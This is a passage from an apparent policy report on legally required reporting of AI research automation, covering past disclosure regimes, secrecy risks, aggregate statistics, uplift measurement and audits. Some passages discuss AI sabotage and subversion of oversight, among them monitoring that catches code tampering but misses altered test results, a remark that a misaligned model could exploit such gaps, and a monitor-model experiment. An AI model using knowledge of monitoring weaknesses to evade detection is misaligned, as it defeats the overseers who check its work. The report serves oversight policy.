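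The immunity would also matter less to AI researchers. Pilots value it because the FAA can punish them for flying at the wrong altitude, whereas no US regulator can punish an engineer for letting AI agents work without review. Reporting is also mandatory for the worst events in aviation, where aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents.

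### Toxic releases: numbers with few checks

Before 1987, nobody tracked toxic emissions across the United States. Congress changed that with the Toxics Release Inventory, which covers factories with at least ten full-time employees. *Toxic chemical release forms* (2011), a section of the U.S. Code, requires a factory to report if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. The factory files a standard form every year, which a senior official signs to certify that it is accurate and complete. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the data online.

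The legal duty to report to the inventory therefore made companies say much more than they had before. But Congress did not require them to measure anything new, so a factory can choose to stay ignorant. It may use whatever data it already has, or reasonable estimates if it has none. The EPA must make everyone use common units, but two factories can arrive at a number of pounds by very different methods.

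Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA called the program one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting public health. Researchers have since disputed how much of the fall was real.

Part of the decline in reported releases may come from the reporting threshold. Suppose one factory processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical and releases 1,000, while another processes 40,000 pounds and releases 2,000. The next year, the first factory processes 24,000 pounds and releases 950, and the second changes nothing. Actual releases have fallen by less than 2 percent, but reported releases have fallen by a third, because the first factory is now below the threshold and no longer has to file. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What do we really know?* that such non-reporting could explain up to 40 percent of the decline that Massachusetts recorded, and could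 put factories in the wrong quarter of an environmental ranking up to 45 percent of the time.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' emissions reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measured ones. It also tested the reports against Benford's law, a pattern in many large sets of numbers in which about 30 percent of figures start with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid didn't fit the pattern, which suggested that factories were not estimating those emissions accurately. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied a similar test to lead and found evidence that later reports were more accurate, but described the improvement as a puzzle.

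Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica investigated figures on the EPA's public website that appeared to show dangerous emissions in Portland, Oregon, and found that they were false. The figures had prompted no public outcry or enforcement action, so publication alone had not led anyone to correct them.

Even a real fall in pollution might have had a cause other than disclosure. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) found that oil refineries did become substantially cleaner, without switching to chemicals that were not on the reporting list. But much of the improvement was a side effect of ordinary limits on other pollutants. Bui thought disclosure most likely worked through state and local governments, which used the data to write stricter rules. She also described the data as "riddled with errors,"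 including totals smaller than the sum of their parts, and noted that quality surveys covered only about 50 plants.

### Cyberattacks: a deadline with a vague trigger

The SEC's four-day deadline for disclosing material cyberattacks took effect in December 2023. The four days start when a company decides that an attack is material, not when it discovers the attack, although it may not delay that decision unreasonably. Companies file under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important news between quarterly reports.

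The early filings partly support the chilling argument, because lawyers' caution shaped them. But that caution led companies to file too readily as well as to write too little. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) reports that early filers hedged on whether their incident was material, or said outright that it was not. In IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025), one commentator suggested that companies were filing without describing a material impact partly to avoid SEC claims that they had failed to disclose. The same article cites a finding by BreachRx, a vendor, that only 48 percent of filings gave specific details of how the company responds to incidents.

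In May 2024, an SEC official asked companies to use the mandatory Item 1.05 only for material cyberattacks and to report others under the voluntary Item 8.01. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) documents that they did so. By February 2025, 26 companies had used Item 1.05 since the rule began, and 28 had used Item 8.01 since the official's statement, according to *Cyber Disclosure* (2025). Fifteen months later the totals were 29 and 50, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), which also reports that most of the incidents first disclosed voluntarily were never found to be material.

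It is hard to tell whether 29 is too few. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer filings in the first year than the rise in cyberattacks would suggest, and said that companies filed promptly but gave only the bare minimum of detail. Companies may be avoiding the word "material," or most attacks may not matter much to investors. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because they see only the incidents companies disclose.

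Greenberg Traurig found that recent filings gave more detail about which systems and data an attack affected, particularly the mandatory filings. This is some evidence against the simple argument that a legal duty chills disclosure, although material attacks are bigger and so leave more to describe. None of these counts measures what the same companies would have disclosed without the rule.

Companies had a commercial reason to say little about cybersecurity incidents. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures*, found that share prices fell on average after a mandatory filing, and fell more at smaller companies. Some businesses want to end the requirement, and in 2025 the SEC took comments on a joint petition to rescind it.

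### Which features made the difference

These systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a single feature. Still, immunity and NASA's independence from the agency that issues penalties probably explain much of the candor in aviation reporting. Neither mandatory system offers anything similar.

Because the toxics data used common units, researchers could add up releases, rank factories and find suspicious patterns. Written accounts are much harder to compare. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) describes companies' discussions of cyber risk as scattered through long documents full of legalese.

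The toxics data were reported in standard units but rarely checked. The EPA's air monitors were valuable because they measured pollution independently of the companies' figures. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a usage log that an examiner can read. Such a log is better than an estimate, but it still comes from the company's own systems.

A clear trigger tells companies when to file, but it can distort the results. The toxics threshold was easy to apply, but it made pollution seem to fall faster than it did. Companies have a harder time evading the SEC's trigger by staying just below a number, but they needed official guidance before they used it consistently. A regular report avoids much of this problem because it is due whether or not anything has happened.

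### What this means for AI reporting

The toxics law's largest gap would be the easiest to close, and ARI's duty to report set figures and keep records would mostly close it. A duty to measure directly addresses willful ignorance, as in the last row of the invented example, if the penalty is large enough and the regulator is likely to notice a violation. It does not reduce chilling and might make it worse, since lawyers worry about what records contain.

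A duty to measure also works better for some indicators than others. A company can sample its AI's work and count how much of it people reviewed. But a duty to count AI subversion incidents would reward companies with weak monitoring, which would catch fewer of them, unless companies also had to report the results of red-teaming their oversight.

Employees could make the duty easier to enforce by reporting violations. Toner and colleagues note that most whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct. If the law required a company to measure human review, quietly stopping would be illegal, so more of those protections could apply. ARI would protect whistleblowers who disclose violations and let their reports prompt an examination of the company.

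ARI's protections for truthful disclosures and honest mistakes address chilling by giving lawyers less reason to remove every uncertain estimate. But ARI would not give companies immunity under state law, so their lawyers would still consider how a filing might look in a lawsuit. Keeping the filings confidential should limit the kind of market reaction that Block measured. Confidentiality also makes willful ignorance less attractive, as the third row of the example shows.

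Congress could go further and copy the FAA's narrower rule, under which the agency may not use the report itself as evidence but may punish a violation that it discovers another way. That would protect companies that report candidly without letting them escape liability just by reporting a violation. The rule would work poorly for the required figures, because a regulator must be able to act on them, but much better for voluntary accounts of near-misses.

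A statute that sets broad categories and leaves the details to rules mainly answers the argument from flexibility. It also helps a little with willful ignorance, because the regulator can add a measurement when companies find a way around the existing ones. The toxics law shows that this can work. The EPA can add a chemical by rule, and anyone can petition it to do so. The list grew from over 300 substances in 1987 to more than 600 by 1995. The agency can also lower a threshold, as it did for lead in 2001, when it cut the threshold to 100 pounds, according to slides by Bennear (2008).

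But Congress restricted how often the EPA can require toxics reports, and copying that restriction would be a serious mistake for AI. The EPA can never require the reports more than once a year, and it must notify Congress and wait at least 12 months before starting to write a rule that makes them less frequent. An AI regulator with those limits might still be collecting annual reports after a company had automated most of its research. Under flexible rules, though, a company that cannot predict the next set of questions may be more guarded in answering the current ones.

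Keeping informal channels open alongside the duty is the most direct way to address the risk that companies will say less. The SEC's experience is encouraging, since voluntary filings kept growing after its mandatory rule took effect. Some companies probably filed voluntarily to protect themselves in case an incident later proved material, so the duty may have encouraged those reports. Informal channels do little about companies that choose not to measure, because those companies have no results to share.

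The channel would probably need a recipient separate from the regulator, as aviation has. If the Commerce Department became the regulator, a company might stop talking to CAISI, which is part of the department, for fear that what it said would reach the officials who impose penalties. Congress could bar CAISI from sharing what companies tell it, but the ban would need an exception for serious danger, much as the FAA's protection excludes accidents and crimes. Lawyers would then advise companies to say least about events close to that exception, which the government most needs to hear about.

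## What disclosure could give away

Companies also have reasons for secrecy that have little to do with penalties. A disclosure could help competitors copy a company's methods, or lead competitors that learn they are behind to race harder. It could also show a foreign state what to steal and how, or give officials a way to pressure the company. A figure that poses one of these risks may not pose the others.

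Charnock, Moreno and colleagues wrote *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) for a workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing four categories of information.

| Category | Benefit of disclosure | Risk | Suggested precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Outsiders can follow the pace of internal progress | Reveals strategy and may make competitors speed up | Publish summaries, delay some details, and report the rest privately |
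| Usage | Outsiders can judge how much harm an internal failure might do | Reveals workflows and new uses of AI, and may attract criticism | Describe uses broadly in public and give details to trusted third parties |
| Safety measures | Outsiders can see whether a company has tested its protections | Exposes weaknesses in monitoring and security | Publish redacted accounts and send details through secure channels |
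| Governance | Outsiders can see who may use the models, and for what | Embarrasses companies with weak rules | Publish summaries and keep outside reviews confidential |

The paper concludes that companies can manage most of these risks. This is a reasoned judgment supported by examples of past disclosures, and the paper does not measure what competitors learned from them. Most of the precautions send sensitive details to regulators or auditors instead of the public, which helps against competitors and foreign spies but doesn't help a company that mainly fears the government.

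### Methods that competitors could copy

Suppose a company reports that 42 percent of its experiment compute goes to autonomous work. A competitor learns how heavily the company relies on AI agents, but not what the agents do. Suppose the company also explains that its agents write training problems, try each one on a small model, throw out those that the model always or never solves, and rewrite the rest. A competitor could start copying that workflow within days.

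Some compute figures are more revealing. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of how a company allocates compute could alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before the model's release. That is a good reason to keep a full breakdown confidential, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates it as highly sensitive. The single share in ARI's proposed filing would reveal less, and the capital share probably even less.

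Oversight figures carry almost none of this risk. Knowing that people review 20 percent of another company's AI-written code doesn't help anyone build a better model. If competitors copied a good way of monitoring agents, that would be a benefit.

This helps settle part of a disagreement between IFP and Anthropic. IFP thinks the sensitivity of automation data is manageable, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," as co-founder Sam McCandlish put it in ETV Bharat.

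The two positions conflict directly on one item, IFP's proposal that each company publish a breakdown of what is driving its progress. Anthropic has the better argument. If a company revealed that most of its recent gains came from one kind of training data, competitors could move people and compute to that area without knowing any details. IFP's exception for new breakthroughs wouldn't solve this, because a breakdown could be useful even if it revealed no breakthrough.

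Anthropic's argument doesn't apply to most of the other indicators. The company let METR publish the estimated rate of acceleration, its staff's own productivity estimates and, according to The Indian Express, the months in which three unreleased models finished training. It presumably didn't think these would help competitors much, though a company with less impressive figures might have been more reluctant to publish them. The roadmap argument is also no reason to withhold review rates or the share of staged sabotage that monitoring misses, since competitors couldn't learn from either how to speed up their research.

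Outsiders can't fully test Anthropic's claim even where it is plausible. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. A competitor would struggle to plan its research around evidence that Anthropic itself finds hard to interpret, but might still find a useful technique in it.

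### Learning that a competitor is ahead

The figures that reveal least about a company's methods may be the most likely to intensify a race, because competitors don't need to know how a company doubled its pace to be alarmed by it. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one company visibly moved compute toward internal use, others might feel compelled to automate faster. Disclosing the share of research that AI leads, staff estimates of uplift, the pace of progress, or the gap between internal and released models could have the same effect.

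The paper offers no evidence of how large this effect would be, and disclosure could have the opposite effect. A company that has automated 30 percent of its research may assume that its competitors have reached 60 percent, and it would have less reason to hurry if it learned that they were at 40. Companies also know a good deal about each other already, since Anthropic, OpenAI and METR have all published figures. Mowshowitz reports that METR's assessment led many people, some of whom may well work for competitors, to expect advanced AI sooner.

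A quarterly ranking by company would still add to what developers know, because each would see exactly where it ranked. Publishing the figures a year late would weaken this effect, but the public would also lose most of its warning. Confidential reporting avoids this problem better than any form of publication.

Disclosing oversight figures could start a race to reduce oversight. A company that reviews half of its AI's work might cut back if it learned that its competitors review only a fifth. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar risk, that a developer could point to competitors with weaker governance to argue that its own is good enough. But they also expect some companies to improve in order to be seen as the best. That incentive depends on naming the companies. An anonymous average would not embarrass the careless ones, but a careful company could still see from it that it had room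 to relax.

### What a foreign state could use

A foreign state could copy published methods just as a domestic competitor could, so the same indicators carry that risk. It could also use disclosures to plan a theft. A report on the gap between internal and released models could show which company has something worth stealing, especially if it included evidence that an unreleased model was much better at hacking. Permission lists, monitoring designs and detailed incident reports could show how to gain access.

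For example, a permission list might show that agents can change training code without approval. A spy would then know that taking over one of those agents could be enough to tamper with the next model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes broad summaries of permissions as less sensitive than detailed lists, but one of its sample summaries, that AI can commit code to any repository by itself, would be very useful to an attacker.

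The level of detail matters for red-teaming results too. An attacker learns little from a company's report that its monitoring catches 80 percent of staged sabotage. But if the company reports that monitoring catches 95 percent of attempts to tamper with code and only 30 percent of attempts to alter test results, the attacker knows to try altering test results. A misaligned model could use the same information. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate safeguards, which catch bad behavior, from alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves. Describing alignment practices generally doesn't expose a specific weakness. The capital share, staff surveys and an overall review rate wouldn't help a thief much either.

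Complete secrecy also weakens security. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He could do that only because Anthropic gave him access. His work supports sharing the details with trusted outsiders, but not publishing them.

### The Pentagon dispute

Companies that distrust the government can cite its treatment of Anthropic in 2026. According to an October report by The Next Web, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In March it declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government stop contractors from using Anthropic's products.

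As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the government relied on two laws, and the courts have split. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements on AI policy. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, accepting the government's finding that the software was "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the court thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

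Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

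None of this involved a report on research automation, but officials could have used one against Anthropic. Suppose the company had told the government that people reviewed only 5 percent of the changes its agents made to training code. Officials could have cited the figure as further evidence that someone might manipulate the model. A Trump-aligned think tank that opposes the rehearing has already used Anthropic's statements about the threats from frontier AI against the company, as Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

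A military that depends on a model has good reason to ask whether the supplier could change it. The appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government made that decision without any mandatory filings, so keeping automation figures secret would not have protected the company.

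The risk of misuse is greatest for review rates, incident reports and other evidence of weak control over a model. Governments also need these indicators most for oversight, so withholding them would defeat much of the purpose of reporting. It would be better to restrict how officials can use them. Congress could bar the receiving agency from sharing filings with officials who award contracts, require a record of everyone who reads the filings, and let companies challenge misuse in court. A broad national security exception would weaken these limits, since the Pentagon would probably invoke it.

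### Whether an agency could keep the filings secret

CAISI already handles some sensitive material. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so that government testers could try to defeat them. That shows some trust, but securing every leading developer's filings year after year would be a much bigger job. IFP also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, which would give CAISI's experts more influence but make it harder to keep the filings away from political appointees.

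Past breaches at federal agencies suggest that information disclosed to the government could be stolen. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system that holds the SEC's company filings. The SEC alleged in 2019 that traders had used the stolen information to make at least $4.1 million. In 2023, hackers linked to China got into the email account of the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI.

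An agency can limit the damage from a theft by collecting less. Compute shares and review rates fit in a short filing, and a thief would gain little from them. Examiners could inspect permission lists and monitoring designs at the company without taking copies.

The Freedom of Information Act is a smaller threat than hacking, because an agency may withhold material under any of nine exemptions. The fourth covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A company could therefore lose protection for a figure it had already published.

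ARI's blueprint mentions only trade secrets. A review rate probably isn't one, because courts define the term narrowly in Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) cases, but it would probably qualify as confidential commercial information. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting the filings by name, since FOIA's third exemption covers records that another law protects. An exemption only permits an agency to withhold a record, but the Trade Secrets Act adds criminal penalties for federal employees who release confidential business information without authorization. Neither law prevents authorized sharing inside the government.

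### What an industry average reveals

Even a published average can reveal information about competitors, because there are few frontier developers and each one knows its own figure. Suppose five companies report what share of their experiment compute goes to autonomous work, and the government publishes an average of 40 percent. The five figures must add up to 200, so a company at 30 percent can subtract its own figure, divide the remaining 170 by four, and learn that the others average 42.5 percent. If only two companies reported, with the same average, the total would be 80, and the company at 30 percent would know its competitor's exact figure, 50 percent.

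When five companies' figures are published as an average, each company can learn more from it than the public can, because it can subtract its own figure from the total. Voluntary disclosure makes the problem worse, because if three of a company's four competitors also published their own figures, it could work out the fourth exactly. Changes in membership can reveal a company's figure even to the public. If a sixth company joined and the average rose from 40 to 42 percent, the total would have gone from 200 to 252, which would put the newcomer at about 52 percent if the others hadn't changed much.

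Statistical agencies have dealt with this problem for decades. Under a minimum-contributor rule, an agency publishes a figure only if enough organizations contributed to it, commonly at least three. With three contributors, none can calculate another's figure alone, though two could calculate the third's by sharing their own.

Dominance rules cover totals in which one or two contributors are much larger than the rest. Suppose five developers use 60, 30, 4, 3 and 3 units of compute for autonomous research, and an agency publishes the total of 100. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 30 and learn that the largest uses at most 70, which is within 17 percent of the true figure. One common test, the p-percent rule, blocks publication if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contributor's figure to within a set percentage. With a limit of 20 percent, the agency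 could not publish this total, even though five companies contributed. A simpler rule blocks any total in which the top one or two contributors account for more than a set share.

US antitrust agencies used similar limits for surveys of prices and wages in health care until they withdrew the guidance in 2023. To be clearly safe, a survey needed at least five contributors, none with more than 25 percent of the weight, and data more than three months old. Five AI developers would just meet the first two conditions if each counted equally. If the average were weighted by compute, the largest would probably exceed 25 percent.

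With so few companies, an agency could safely publish only a handful of national figures. It should use simple averages of percentages instead of compute totals, and avoid separate figures for smaller groups, such as developers above a certain size. Rounding would also help. If the average for two companies were rounded to the nearest ten, the company at 30 percent would know only that its competitor was between 40 and 60. But rounding could also hide a real change of several points from the public.

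Rounding does less to prevent racing. If five companies had a rounded average of 40 percent, the company at 30 percent could still calculate that the other four averaged between about 36 and 49 percent, so it would know it was behind.

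## Whether the figures can be defined and checked

Deciding who may see a figure matters little if companies can honestly calculate it in ways that give very different answers. An indicator is suitable for law only if different companies would apply its definition in the same way and an outsider can check the records behind it. Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are among the easiest figures to collect, but they are hard to define consistently and hard to check.

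### Asking the staff

In early 2025, METR tested such estimates in a randomized trial of 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterward they believed it had made them 20 percent faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

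AI tools have since improved so much that the slowdown finding is out of date. The misjudgment is still relevant, because people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped at all.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18 percent for developers from the first trial and by 4 percent for new ones, but neither result ruled out zero effect. By then many developers did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR decided that the data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit, since the missing tasks were likely the ones where AI helped most.

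A legal duty to report uplift would face the same problem, because uplift compares work done with AI to work done without it. At a company whose staff delegate all their coding to AI, there may be hardly anyone still working without it to compare against. METR is considering shorter trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each person to use AI for everything or nothing. A regulator could pay for an occasional study like that, but a company could hardly run one every quarter.

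A staff survey can also be badly designed, like the one Anthropic used in its February risk report to rule out automated AI research. The key question for the 16 respondents was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified several faults:

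- The lowest answer available was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 percent would have picked the same answer as one who thought it was 45 percent.
- The survey's title named the risk level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the heading above the key question mentioned capabilities "we don't expect to see."
- Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with only those five, one of whom never directly answered the question, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

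METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Most of the faults are easy to fix with neutral wording, more respondents and a box where people can enter any percentage. A deeper objection was that Anthropic had asked about the wrong thing. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction.

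Even with a well-run survey, a company can choose which statistic to report and pick the most flattering. A commentator on the online forum LessWrong, wunan, pointed out that one group of heavy AI users at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2x but a mean above 3x. A few very high responses can produce such a gap. If five people report 1.5, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.2.

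### Counting the output

Anthropic's productivity figures from spring 2026 show how far apart different measures can be. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the "four times" from the company's March staff poll could mean at least three things:

- AI is as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including thinking and meetings.
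- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees. This is worth much less, because extra people can't speed up steps that have to happen in order.
- The work that employees did last week would have taken four times as long without AI. This may be worth even less, because some of it was work they would never have bothered to do by hand.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that the uplift in the first sense was only about 1.55 times. That guess may have been too low. Mowshowitz notes that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, less than METR's November assessment suggests.

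Counting code avoids asking anyone's opinion, but it exaggerates the gain because coding is only part of research. Suppose a project takes ten days, with five for coding and five for everything else, such as choosing an experiment and interpreting the results. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes 0.625 days, and the whole project takes 5.625:

10 ÷ (5 + 5/8) ≈ 1.8

The researcher is 1.8 times as fast, not eight times. Even instant coding would only double the speed.

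In this example, though, the researcher also writes only 1.8 times as much code per day, because each project needs the same amount. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding and other research work can't be so rigidly linked at Anthropic, as long as people are spending their time sensibly. Kwa assumes instead that extra code adds value with diminishing returns, and that coding used to take half of a researcher's time:

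uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result changes little under different assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work, but it falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up important code less than trivial code.

A bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is still worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of it. In METR's first trial, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as it was, Kwa's estimate drops to about 2. Researchers now also produce code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks. If half of the code left after adjusting for wordiness were worthless, useful output would have grown by a factor of only 2.2, and the same formula would give an uplift of about 1.5. Kwa thinks such large effects are unlikely and settles on about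 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

Faster researchers also don't speed up the whole company by the same amount, because experiments need compute. Under a rough formula that Kwa borrows from Redwood, an uplift of 2.8 makes research progress about 1.8 times as fast if compute stays the same.

| Anthropic in spring 2026 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| 8 times | Merged code per contributor, compared with before 2025 |
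| 4 times | Median employee's estimate of their own output with AI |
| About 2.5 times | Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift from coding agents |
| About 1.55 times | Redwood Research's guess at researcher uplift |
| Well short of 2 times | Anthropic's view of AI's effect on its overall pace of progress |

These differences matter most when a company sets a threshold. Anthropic wrote that uplift from AI would have to be about ten times what it had observed to double the company's overall progress. Taken literally, that means an uplift of about 40 times, while the figure in Redwood's model is 5.3. A regulator who read only that the company was "well short" of doubling could not tell which estimate the company was using.

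### How a definition changes the number

Suppose a company finishes 1,000 research tasks in a quarter and AI leads 260 of them, or 26 percent. That share seems more reliable than an estimate of speed, but it still depends on what someone counts as a task and how they decide who led it.

| Type of task (invented figures) | Tasks | Led by AI | Hours each would take a person without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
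| Small fixes | 600 | 240 | 2 |
| Experiments | 350 | 20 | 20 |
| Choosing research directions | 50 | 0 | 40 |

The company can honestly report different figures for the same work, depending on how it counts or weights tasks. If it leaves out small fixes, AI leads 20 of 400 tasks, or 5 percent. If it weights each task by the hours a person would need, AI leads about 9 percent. If it logs each AI-led fix as three tasks (finding the bug, fixing it and testing the fix), AI leads 740 of 1,480, or 50 percent.

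The definition of "led" matters just as much. Anthropic's August figure rises from 26 percent to more than 90 percent if the threshold is lowered by one level on Epoch AI's scale. Review rates also depend on definitions, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that one company may count a quick glance as human review while another counts only a detailed audit.

Averages per person depend on who is in the group. Anthropic divides its code by "active contributors," meaning everyone who has written code in the past 12 months. The average falls if salespeople start writing small scripts, and it rises if occasional coders stop, even though nobody is working faster. Kwa doubts that this explains much of the eightfold increase, but a company could adjust a figure it had to report by changing who is in the group.

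Once a figure has consequences, companies have a reason to choose the version that suits them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people tend to optimize it instead of what it was meant to track. A company that feared regulation could have employees briefly approve each step of an AI-led task and then classify the task as closely directed. A company trying to impress investors could split tasks, as in the example. If a law set a minimum review rate, staff could meet it by approving hundreds of changes an hour without reading them.

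A regulator could make the figures harder to game by fixing the definitions before the quarter begins and requiring figures that can be checked against each other. For example, a high review rate would be less convincing if reviewers spent ten seconds on each change, or if many defects turned up later. An auditor could also insert known errors into a safe copy of the code and count how many the reviewers catch. When a definition has to change, companies could report both versions for a few quarters so the trend stays visible.

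### Checking a company's answer

An auditor would start with records that companies already have reasons to keep. Agent logs show what an AI system did, code repositories show who approved a change, and computing clusters record which jobs used which chips.

Comparing these records can reveal gaps. If a cluster supplied 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, logged jobs account for 88 million, and idle time and repairs account for 5 million, the company has to explain the other 7 million. A gap could mean that the company doesn't fully understand its own activities or that it is trying to mislead the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call this comparison compute accounting and warn that it is technically difficult, so less thorough audits will probably have to take some of the company's claims on trust.

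To check the share of work led by AI, the auditor could draw 300 tasks at random from the company's log, read the records and decide who led each one. Suppose AI led 78 of them, or 26 percent. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The true share of logged tasks is therefore probably between 21 and 31 percent. That range is narrow enough to show that a company's report of 10 percent was wrong, but the estimate is not precise enough to confirm a five-point rise since the previous quarter. Both quarters' estimates have sampling error, and the margin on the difference is about seven points. Halving the margin would require four times as many tasks, or 1,200.

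The calculation also assumes that the auditor classifies every task correctly. If two auditors disagreed about 30 of the 300 tasks, choosing one auditor's answers over the other's could change the result by up to ten percentage points, twice the margin of error. Clearer definitions would then improve the estimate more than a bigger sample would.

Random sampling often misses rare events. An auditor who found no sabotage in 300 tasks could say only that the true rate was probably below 1 percent. At a company that runs a million tasks a quarter, that would allow for up to 10,000 cases of sabotage.

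Sampling also cannot detect tasks missing from the log. Suppose the company did 10,000 tasks but logged only 9,000, and AI led all of the missing 1,000. The auditor would still estimate 26 percent from the sample, but the true share would be about 33 percent. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong estimate. To find the missing tasks, the auditor would need a separate source, such as compute records, code history, or an employee who knew about them.

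Auditors will want AI to help read the logs, but this has limits. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model monitored another for signs that it was pursuing a side task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength. An auditor with access only to public models might therefore struggle to check the work of a company's best internal models.

### How much an audit can establish

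Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. Their framework covers safety and security in general, but it also suits figures on research automation.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Typical access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one AI system and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
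| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, compute records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, systems and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

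The 300-task audit would fit best at level 2, which can catch carelessness and selective reporting but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Level 2 is enough for a first reporting law if there are penalties for lying and protections for whistleblowers. An international agreement to slow AI development would need a higher level, because a government might have a strong reason to help its companies cheat. Brundage and colleagues think it may require level 4.

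In January 2026, they thought level 1 was achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027, but only with heavy investment. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic resembled level 2 in its length, interviews and use of internal data, although METR was estimating the pace of progress, not checking a filing.

The supply of auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. If each audit took as much work as METR's assessment, auditing five developers every quarter would take about a dozen people working full time. That is a small number, but they would need deep technical knowledge and no financial ties to the companies. The six signers of the White House Accord will be looking for auditors at the same time. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors, training academic researchers to help, and creating a body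 to inspect the auditors' work. The shortage is real, although Brundage's organization, AVERI, promotes AI auditing and so has an interest in the field growing.

An auditor's independence depends partly on who pays it. Financial auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' dependence on a few large clients for most of their income. There are so few frontier developers that almost any AI auditor would be in the same position. At level 3 and above, the framework therefore requires someone other than the company to pay the auditor, such as a government or a fund to which all developers contribute.

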